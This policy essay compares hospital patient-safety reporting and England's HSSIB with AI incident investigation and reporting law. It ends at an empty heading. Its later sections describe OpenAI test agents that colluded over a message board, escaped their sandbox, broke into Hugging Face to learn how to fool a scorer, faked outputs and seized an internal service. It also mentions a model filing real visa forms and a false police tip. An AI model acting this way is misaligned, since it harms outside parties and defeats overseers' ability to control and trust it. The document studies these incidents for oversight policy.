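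A leader of a Patient Safety Organization (PSO) gave patient falls as an example of duplicated data collection. Hospitals already send data on falls to Medicare, which uses them to adjust payments. The PSO needs different data to learn how to prevent falls, so staff have to collect information about the same events again. Better forms would do more to reduce this duplication than stronger secrecy would.

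But some hospitals do fear lawsuits. About a quarter of those working with a patient safety organization (PSO) in 2019 called uncertainty about the legal protection a challenge. Inspectors heard in 2025 that some hospitals avoid PSOs altogether because courts might open their reports. Others worry that HHS would punish them for events they send to the national database, although HHS can't see who sent them. Supporters of secrecy can fairly say that it has never been fully tested, because hospitals didn't trust the law to protect them.

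This is the best argument for clearer protection, though it rests on what hospitals say they would do. Hospitals benefit from privilege in court whether or not it improves care, so they have reason to ask for more of it. Patient advocates told the same inspectors that some hospitals misuse the system by reporting events to a PSO solely to keep the information from families. The inspectors did not establish whether this happens, and the confidentiality rules make it difficult to examine why hospitals sent particular documents.

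Susan Scheutzow tested an older version of the argument in a 1999 law review article on state peer review, subtitled *High Cost But No Benefit*. She used disciplinary actions that hospitals had reported to a federal database of doctors to compare states with different levels of protection. Stronger protection did not seem to lead to more disciplinary actions. That counts against the claim that secrecy helps committees deal with dangerous colleagues. It is weaker evidence about whether secrecy helps hospitals learn from errors, because a committee might respond to a tenfold overdose by redesigning the order screen, which would not appear in the database.

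Nobody has shown that the federal system reduces repeated harm. The inspectors found little research on whether it has made patients safer nationally. The fall from 27% to 25% is small, and many other things changed in hospitals during those ten years. Harm might have risen without PSOs. Testing this would require comparing hospitals that joined one with hospitals that didn't, and the two groups probably differ in other ways.

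### Do more reports prove that secrecy works?

People who think so often cite Denmark's 2001 aviation law, because pilots' reports rose sharply after it passed. Denmark extended the idea to hospitals with a patient safety law that took effect in 2004. Hospital staff must report adverse events, and their employers, regulators and courts can't punish them for reporting. The law also requires hospitals to act on the reports and the national health authority to share what it learns.

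A nurse in Denmark therefore has three new reasons to report a tenfold overdose: the law requires it, the report can't lead to punishment, and someone has to act on the information. As with the pilots, a rise in reports wouldn't show how much each reason contributed. Denmark also compensates injured patients through a public scheme that doesn't require them to prove negligence, so a patient there needs the hospital's internal documents less than a patient in Kentucky does.

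American hospitals have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a hospital joins a PSO and, in the same year, replaces a four-page paper form with a short one on the nurses' phones. Managers also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake, and they start sending each ward a monthly note about what they fixed. Reports rise from 200 a year to 600. The hospital's lawyers will credit the PSO's legal protection, but the increase may have come from the other changes, since the nurses may never have heard of the protection.

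Protecting staff from punishment and keeping information from patients also address different fears. A hospital can address most of the reasons the Iranian nurses didn't report errors without hiding anything from an injured patient. The law probably protected all of Edmondson's hospital units equally, and their managers had more effect on error reporting.

A hospital could separate some of these effects cheaply. It could give every ward the short form, send the monthly notes to a randomly chosen half, and compare what the two groups report. It could then check a sample of charts to see whether any extra reports came from better detection. Legal privilege is harder to randomize because it applies to a whole state or country, so a good study of Florida's experience would be very useful.

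The evidence from pilots and air traffic controllers is about fear of punishment, so it lends little support to keeping a hospital's findings from the patient. Privilege may still be worthwhile for the interviews in a root cause analysis, but a law could require hospitals to separately disclose the dates, doses, software versions and earlier incidents.

### Reports about AI used in hospitals

American healthcare has begun to route AI errors into this system. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance asks hospitals to treat an AI near miss or injury like any other patient safety event. A hospital should record the event internally and, where appropriate, send details through a PSO or another existing channel after removing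 anything that identifies the patient. If the AI is a regulated medical device, the hospital should also use the Food and Drug Administration's reporting routes.

The guidance calls this "voluntary, blinded reporting". Blinded means that other hospitals learn about the error but not where it happened, which would usually be enough for them to guard against a tenfold overdose. The guidance also argues that voluntary reports will avoid a "stifling regulatory burden". However, a hospital that does not report its worst AI errors would face no consequences under this arrangement, which is a reason to be careful about relying on voluntary reports alone.

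The guidance gives patients a limited role. It says hospitals should notify them, when appropriate, if AI directly affects their care. A hospital might tell a patient on admission that its doctors use an AI assistant but never disclose that the assistant proposed the dose that put the patient in intensive care.

The Joint Commission followed the 2025 guidance with a voluntary certification in 2026. 24x7 Magazine's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* lists its five areas, including governance, data management and the monitoring of safety performance. Reporting to outsiders, one of the guidance's seven elements, isn't one of the five areas, though it may come under monitoring. CHAI has also opened a trial version of its AI registry. The guidance presented the registry as an example of voluntary reporting, but CHAI's *Building Trust Together* describes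 it as a place for model cards, which summarize how a model works and its known limits. Model cards could help a hospital choose an assistant, but they wouldn't inform it of recent incidents elsewhere.

In August 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, invited hospitals and clinicians to report AI errors, malfunctions and near misses to its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has handled reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can issue a warning to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. This addresses two common complaints about reporting systems, that nobody replies and that nothing changes. The new channel runs alongside ECRI's own patient safety organization (PSO), according to HIT Consultant.

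ECRI also surveyed 124 people in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance at hospitals. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 31% had come across an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading in the previous year. More worryingly, 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, and 35% were unsure. These numbers are small, since 9% is about 11 people, and they count people who knew of an error, so they can't show how often AI errors happen. The number who were unsure suggests that hospitals have trouble noticing AI errors.

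AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health said at a 2026 event that his organization's evaluations found multiple errors in each patient encounter, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. The drafts left out important things that patient and doctor had discussed, or included things that didn't belong. If a hospital's doctors see 2,000 patients a day, staff won't file an incident form for every visit. The hospital would learn more by checking a random sample of the notes against recordings of the visits, and it could do so without promising anyone secrecy.

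Counts of AI incidents also lack a reliable denominator, according to *From model failure to system harm* (2026). Suppose PSOs receive 10 reports about one dosing assistant and 30 about another. If the first drafted 1,000 orders and the second drafted 100,000, their reported error rates are 1% and 0.03%. Hospitals would need to know how often each product was used before deciding which to stop using. The paper proposes that each report also record the product's version, what the AI received and produced, how the user responded, and what happened next.

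Many hospitals may not have these details. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) discusses gaps in how hospitals track their AI tools. A hospital that doesn't know which version of the assistant was running on the night of the overdose can't tell its PSO, and the developer may have replaced that version by the time anyone asks. The developer could identify the version from its logs, but the Act was written for healthcare providers. It doesn't require the developer to report to a PSO, and it wouldn't normally protect the developer's own postmortem.

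The government is also less able to improve the system than it was when the Joint Commission published its guidance. AHRQ, the agency that certifies PSOs and runs the national database, agreed in 2025 to work on clearer data protection, common definitions of harm and a larger role for patients. Between the start of 2025 and July 2026, about 75% of its staff left or lost their jobs, according to Allen (2026), *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*. By then the agency had not issued a new grant in over a year, and that month it told researchers it was halting at least 104 existing grants, many for work on patient safety. PSOs don't depend on federal money, so they can keep collecting reports about AI, but studies of whether those reports make patients safer have become harder to fund.

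## Independent investigators in English healthcare and at OpenAI

American hospitals can keep much of what they learn from an error secret and are often not required to publish it. England also protects what staff tell its national safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), but HSSIB must publish its findings and can force hospitals to cooperate. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. The researchers had no power to demand anything, and OpenAI decided which dates they would examine and which confidential details they had to leave out.

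### What HSSIB can demand

HSSIB started work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. It was modelled on Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, according to Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* HSSIB normally chooses which incidents to investigate, but the health secretary can order an investigation. It must announce each investigation and explain why if it abandons one.

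Suppose HSSIB investigated the 100 mg overdose. Its staff could enter the hospital, copy the chart, take away a computer if patients didn't need it, and summon the doctor and the nurse to answer questions. They could also demand documents from "any person", which seems to include the developer of the AI assistant. HSSIB might learn something the hospital couldn't have told the patient, such as whether the company had seen the same fault elsewhere, but it might struggle to enforce the demand against a company based abroad. Anyone who obstructs investigators, ignores a demand without a reasonable excuse or knowingly misleads them commits a crime punishable only by a fine.

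Witnesses can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, so the doctor who approved the dose could stay silent about the most important moment. HSSIB needs that doctor to talk willingly. The law tries to make this safe for the doctor by keeping blame out of the report and the interview away from other authorities.

An HSSIB report can't assess blame or legal liability, or whether a professional regulator should act against anyone. It can't name witnesses or the staff involved without their consent. These rules are stricter than a just culture policy because they make no exception for recklessness. If the doctor had known the dose was dangerous, the police or the doctor's regulator would have to prove it with their own evidence.

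The report must set out the facts and HSSIB's analysis, with recommendations to whoever can reduce the risk. Anyone the report might harm sees a draft first, and HSSIB must explain why if it ignores their comments. Everyone who receives a recommendation must reply in writing by a deadline, saying what they plan to do. HSSIB may publish the reply, but it can't make anyone carry out the plan. If HSSIB recommended that the developer test how the assistant reads decimals before every update, the developer could reply that its existing tests were good enough.

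### Protected material

The Act prohibits HSSIB from disclosing "protected material", which covers nearly everything it holds about an incident that isn't already public. An investigator who knowingly leaks an interview can be fined, and so can someone who passes on protected material from a draft report. HSSIB can still use the material in its published report if it decides the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of discouraging future witnesses. A patient could therefore read that staff had asked for a second check on doses and that managers had refused, without learning who said so.

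HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists the exceptions that allow the body to disclose protected material to deal with a serious and continuing safety risk, to help an investigation, or in connection with investigating or prosecuting offenses. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, anyone can also apply to the High Court for an order to disclose it. To grant the order, the judge must find that the interests of justice outweigh any risk that disclosure will stop people talking to investigators or make care harder to improve.

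A similar test applies to the published report. Without the High Court's permission, nobody can use it as evidence in a lawsuit, a criminal trial, an employment tribunal or a professional disciplinary case. An injured patient's lawyer could read it to find out which records to ask for, but would have to prove the claim from those records.

These rules don't protect the hospital's own files. The patient can still ask for the chart, and a coroner can question the same nurse. England's rules therefore protect less than Kentucky's rule, which covers a hospital's own root cause analysis.

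No such law covered HSSIB's predecessor, and a court ordered it to disclose evidence from midwives, according to the law firm Clyde & Co (2023). The firm thought that one argument specific to that case was decisive. Even so, a midwife who had heard about the order would have had reason to be careful about what to tell the next investigator.

### Objections from families and coroners

The secrecy can leave families worse off than before. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor who acts for patients describes a client who had an arguable right to see the predecessor's documents until the Act removed it. The solicitor calls the new rules a "cloak of secrecy" and points out that they exclude the parents of children whose care is under investigation.

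Supporters can reply that the parents get the published findings, which might have been much less detailed if staff had expected the parents' lawyers to read their interviews. HSSIB must also involve families in its investigations as far as is reasonable and practicable. This is a fair answer for families whose cases HSSIB investigates, but it investigates only selected incidents. Its reports rightly focus on risks to future patients, so they may not help a family that wants to know why a particular doctor ignored a warning.

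Coroners have a different complaint, because their job is to find out how someone died. They normally have legal powers to demand evidence, but the Act stops them from using these powers on HSSIB. A coroner who wants the record of an HSSIB interview has to persuade the High Court, without knowing what the witness said. Deka Chambers' *A coroner's power to order disclosure of documents* (2016) explains that the High Court had already taken this approach in 2016 to investigation records covered by separate 1996 regulations. It ruled that only it could order disclosure and that a coroner had no special right to the records.

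The coroners' objection is easy to understand after the Mid Staffordshire trust withheld the senior doctor's report. The 2022 Act wouldn't protect a report like that, which the hospital wrote and held itself, but it would protect what the same doctor told HSSIB. That distinction seems right, provided coroners have the time and money to interview witnesses again.

### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

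HSSIB may not stay independent for long. In May 2026, in an equality assessment of its *Health Bill*, the government set out plans to abolish HSSIB and transfer its functions to CQC, the care regulator. HSSIB (2026) responded that its priority was to keep the investigators separate from CQC's regulatory work.

The argument for the move, in a passage quoted by Patient Safety Learning, is that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator. This addresses a real weakness, because recipients currently only have to reply to them.

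But American safety programs for pilots and hospitals deliberately keep regulators away from the people who report. Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* reports that one MP pointed out that CQC has a legal duty to act on information it receives, and asked whether staff would still trust the investigators. A nurse who had skipped a check might not want to admit it to an employee of the organization that could prosecute the hospital.

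The government's fact sheet on the *Health Bill* says that CQC staff outside the investigation team won't be able to see protected material unless an exception applies. That keeps the legal protection much as it is, but healthcare staff may trust it less because they can't check for themselves that the material is kept separate. Dutch controllers filed fewer reports after the Schiphol case, which suggests how easily staff can lose that trust.

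CQC has doubts too, and told a parliamentary committee about a possible conflict of interest between its investigatory and regulatory arms, as Pulse reported. It also warned that it might have to argue against itself in the High Court (HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*). This could happen if its inspectors wanted an interview for a prosecution and its investigators opposed the request. In July, MPs considered an amendment to create a separate committee to oversee the investigators (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*). In August, the health department was still defending the bill, saying it "explicitly preserves safe space provisions" (Healthcare Management's *Health risks patient safety bonfire, Lib Dems claim*).

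The 2022 Act requires the health secretary to publish a review of HSSIB's effectiveness by the end of September 2027. Well before that deadline, the government decided to abolish HSSIB. The review could have tested the main claim for protected material by examining whether staff told HSSIB things they hadn't told their own hospitals.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had no equivalent of HSSIB to call in when its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It ran many copies of the models as agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible.

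Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found one another, set up an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, but OpenAI's security staff didn't connect it to their own test until July 20. They told Hugging Face the same day, much faster than OpenAI later told Australia about the Medicare breach. OpenAI took public responsibility on July 21, whatever the law required it to report.

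### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work, and they describe the terms they worked under in unusual detail in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

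On July 29, the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. It also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the material the researchers saw, however, came from the week beginning July 7. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

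The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers as well.

METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the evidence.

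OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It removed details of how the main model had been trained and used, and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in a private version. METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. This helps outsiders judge the redactions a little, but they have to trust METR's opinion of what mattered.

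The extra visits gave METR much more complete evidence. On the first, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts of the agents' work and then about 200 more. In its first draft, METR warned that it couldn't draw confident conclusions from them. On the second visit, the researchers tried to match messages from the board to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the test and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of that activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, and this time the researchers could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them.

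A similar check exposed the missing deaths at Massachusetts General. But METR had no right to the missing transcripts. If OpenAI had refused to provide them, METR could only have told readers that its evidence was incomplete.

Three people also couldn't read all of this material because many transcripts were extremely long, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the reviewing model failed to say clearly that this was deceptive. The researchers spot-checked the model's work and found no case of it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

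### What the two reports found

METR and OpenAI both published their reports on August 26. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) drew on METR's findings, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report in advance and didn't check it.

METR explained the agents' aims in more detail. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and METR found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

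OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find the answers online. A company that accepts this explanation might think that storing the answers more securely is enough to prevent similar attacks. But according to METR, the agents already had the answers, so more secure storage wouldn't have removed their main reason for attacking.

The reports also appear to conflict on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false outputs in at least 96, or about 7%, of the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. All were small tests that METR found easy to spot, and the agents' preparations remained visible. OpenAI may have meant that no agent erased or rewrote an earlier record, which would fit METR's findings. An investigator with authority over both reports could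 have asked OpenAI to clarify this before publication.

They agree that impossible tasks were an important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's main addition was an account of the months before the attack. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs, and let the hacking tests resume on July 7. The first agent broke into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

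OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also traced the behavior to training, which METR had agreed not to investigate. Agents had sometimes earned rewards after getting around a restriction, and such behavior became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI also disclosed that agents later attacked its own infrastructure on July 19, after the period METR investigated.

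OpenAI's promised changes include stronger isolation for tests and wider monitoring of agents' reasoning. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it is easier to build a monitor for an attack the company has already studied than for a new one.

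### What neither report covered

Neither report explains why the people on call on June 27 let the test continue. They may have thought the agents were harmless inside a closed environment, or worried about losing expensive work, or lacked the authority to stop the test. OpenAI says only that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand at the time how important the message board was. It promised clearer rules on who can halt a test and said it was still reviewing how staff respond to such incidents. METR interviewed OpenAI's researchers about the agents, but the company's decisions were outside the scope of its investigation. In a morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference, those decisions would probably have been the main subject.

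Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents are also missing. METR describes them in general terms, saying that they told each agent to use only one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July, which included code and evidence from its own systems. Hugging Face was an unusually well-informed victim, able to publish a competing account in a way that a patient normally can't after an operation.

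METR also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal two weeks before both reports came out, but neither report covers it.

OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other experts, to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way because it can help keep the experts' work privileged. If the work is privileged here, the fullest account of the human decisions may be one that Hugging Face couldn't obtain even in a lawsuit.

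### Was limited access better than none?

Some readers thought METR should have refused the terms, because they gave OpenAI credit for an outside inquiry without the risk of one. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that agents had planned and organized before the period METR examined. In the commenter's view, METR should have asked for the earlier records and, if OpenAI refused, said so publicly and withdrawn. Another commenter raised the same objection and added that METR had some leverage because its involvement was already public.

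A defender replied that METR had never set out to find the root causes and had said so in the report. That answers any charge of deception, but not the complaint that the agreed questions were too narrow. In July, METR itself had published a proposal that set a higher standard for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. Its report lists three subjects from that proposal that it didn't cover at OpenAI: whether the behavior was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

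METR's researchers also acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR doesn't depend on OpenAI's money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months from other sources, or at least without charging for this work, but it does depend on companies letting it in. An HSSIB investigator doesn't face the same problem, because a hospital that dislikes one report can't keep investigators out the next time.

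Still, the case for taking part is stronger. If METR had withdrawn after the second visit, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motives. It might not have learned about the false outputs either, since METR discovered them on the third visit. METR's repeated requests also led OpenAI to supply a much fuller set of transcripts. METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents was good given the time available, but people may mistake it for an independent inquiry into OpenAI itself.

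| | HSSIB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | HSSIB, or the health secretary by order | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets its scope | HSSIB | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions |
| Power to compel | Investigators can enter premises and demand answers and documents, within limits | None, though the researchers could ask for data and interviews |
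| Protection for witnesses | Interviews stay secret unless an exception applies, and reports name nobody without consent | METR describes no legal protection, and its report doesn't name the staff it interviewed |
| Control of publication | HSSIB must publish, after letting people the report might harm comment on a draft | METR wrote the conclusions, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
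| Follow-up | Recipients must state in writing what they will do | METR has no role, and OpenAI's own safety bodies review the fixes |

To study the agents, METR needed access to transcripts more than protection for witnesses. But the people on call in June are in the same position as the nurse in the overdose case. They might explain their decision to an investigator who couldn't pass the interview to their managers or to Hugging Face's lawyers, and would have good reason to be guarded with anyone else.

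### Assessors who stay

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more lasting access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

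Standing access could fix the worst problem with the Hugging Face investigation, which is that it began after the attack was over. An assessor who was already at OpenAI in June might have heard about the alert and asked why the test was still running. Whether standing access helps in this way will depend on the agreed scope, because an assessor whose job is to study how a model reasons may never see a security alert.

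Delay can be reasonable, for example when an assessor finds a weakness that attackers could use and the company needs time to repair it. A delay that lasts until after a new model's release would be harder to justify, because customers and regulators would want the findings before then. A right to ask for a delay at least gives the company less control than a right to impose one.

Anthropic compared the METR staff working there to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR's staff resemble those examiners more in their daily access than in their authority, because the examiners work for a regulator and banks have to admit them, while METR's staff are at Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement. METR is the only organization in both announcements, so it may be the first outsider able to compare how two competing developers handle the same kind of warning, if their confidentiality terms let it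 publish the comparison.

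## Reporting rules and liability relief for AI developers in 2026

METR could study OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI allowed it to, and it isn't clear that OpenAI had to tell any government about the Hugging Face breach. Several governments have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but the thresholds are high. One proposal would require companies to report less serious events as well, and another would reduce the penalties for companies that report incidents. The second is more controversial because it could also protect companies from liability to people they have harmed.

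### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", models. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to warn an authority that can act, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

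- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to a death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
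- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), they shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition.

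| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or an authority that can respond to the danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | The state |
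| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident", such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, which must be reported to national regulators. China has had a narrower rule since 2023 that requires companies to report illegal content to the government (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

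### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recounts that Californian officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold. The attack clearly didn't meet most of the definition, because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The part about deception is less clear. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a scorer, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But the state would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and a company could honestly conclude that it didn't.

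SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Yet the first annual summary could omit the Hugging Face breach, one of the most informative incidents of the year. As of late November, Fischer and Presta found that no case of a model breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the state laws' definition.

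In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, though it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding, and the act's own definition arguably excludes this one. If OpenAI had no duty to report, other companies may notice that its voluntary report led to an investigation. But if an authority accepted every report without question, it would learn only what companies wanted it to know.

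Reporting deadlines matter less than reporting thresholds, and their effect depends on when a company notices the problem. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned it was false in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so with a 72-hour deadline that started when Anthropic found the tip, the police would have learned a few days sooner at most.

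Such a deadline, with a lower threshold, would have mattered more in the Medicare breach, which OpenAI knew about for four weeks before it told Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an American state government, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the organization whose system their model entered. England's duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell the patient. Under California's law, the victim might not find out until the developer or an official chose to tell them.

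The public can have the same trouble. Fischer and Presta note that Google waited nearly two months to disclose Gemini's break-ins, and disclosed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on what data developers must keep, and checks on whether they carry out their planned fixes. The broader reporting requirement would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It would also cover a great many trivial events unless legislators defined a near miss carefully, and a small state office could easily spend its time on reports of blocked requests.

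Even a lower threshold would reach only some of the people who run AI agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. The worm was powered by publicly available AI models and adapted its strategy as it moved between devices. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, no frontier developer is watching the logs, so Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting by others who notice the effects.

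### The federal guidance of October 2026

The United States has no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its model broke out of containment, but in October 2026 the White House acted as if it did. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. On October 9, the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty for failing to report.

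A week later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published federal guidance that described reporting as voluntary. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, from building technical controls before a test to telling affected parties, the government and the public afterwards.

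The most useful part is its definition of a control incident, an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control incident is also a cybersecurity incident if the AI targets a computer system or its data.

The visa applications show how the definition works. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications, and nobody had hacked anything. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident, because the model left the practice environment its operator had chosen. The guidance excludes actions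 that an attacker directed, so it would not cover the episode if an outsider had planted instructions telling the model to file the forms.

The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share both control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

On July 5, before the agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI staff discovered that they had taken over an internal service. Under these definitions, the takeover would very probably count as a control incident, although it affected no outsider. If OpenAI had reported it promptly, the government would have known several days before the first break-in, and officials could at least have asked why OpenAI was about to restart the tests.

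According to Hoefer, the guidance calls on companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and analyze the root causes. They should also write an after-action report, which is much like a postmortem, and strengthen their controls before letting the agents run again. The guidance also calls for logs that are hard to tamper with, which is sensible given the false outputs METR found. Preserving evidence might also help the next outside investigator get a full set of transcripts, which METR had trouble doing.

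It is less clear who should report when several organizations share responsibility. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May with more than 400 participants. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. In the overdose example, the hospital might assume that the developer will report a fault in the assistant, and the developer might never hear that the fault reached a patient.

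The people who receive the reports may not seem neutral either. The NIST center that helped write the guidance is supposed to be independent, but the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has assigned one of its leaders, defense undersecretary Emil Michael, to build a separate government reporting system. A company that reports a near miss through that system will be reporting to the same task force that warned of consequences for late notice.

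### Why companies avoid recording harm

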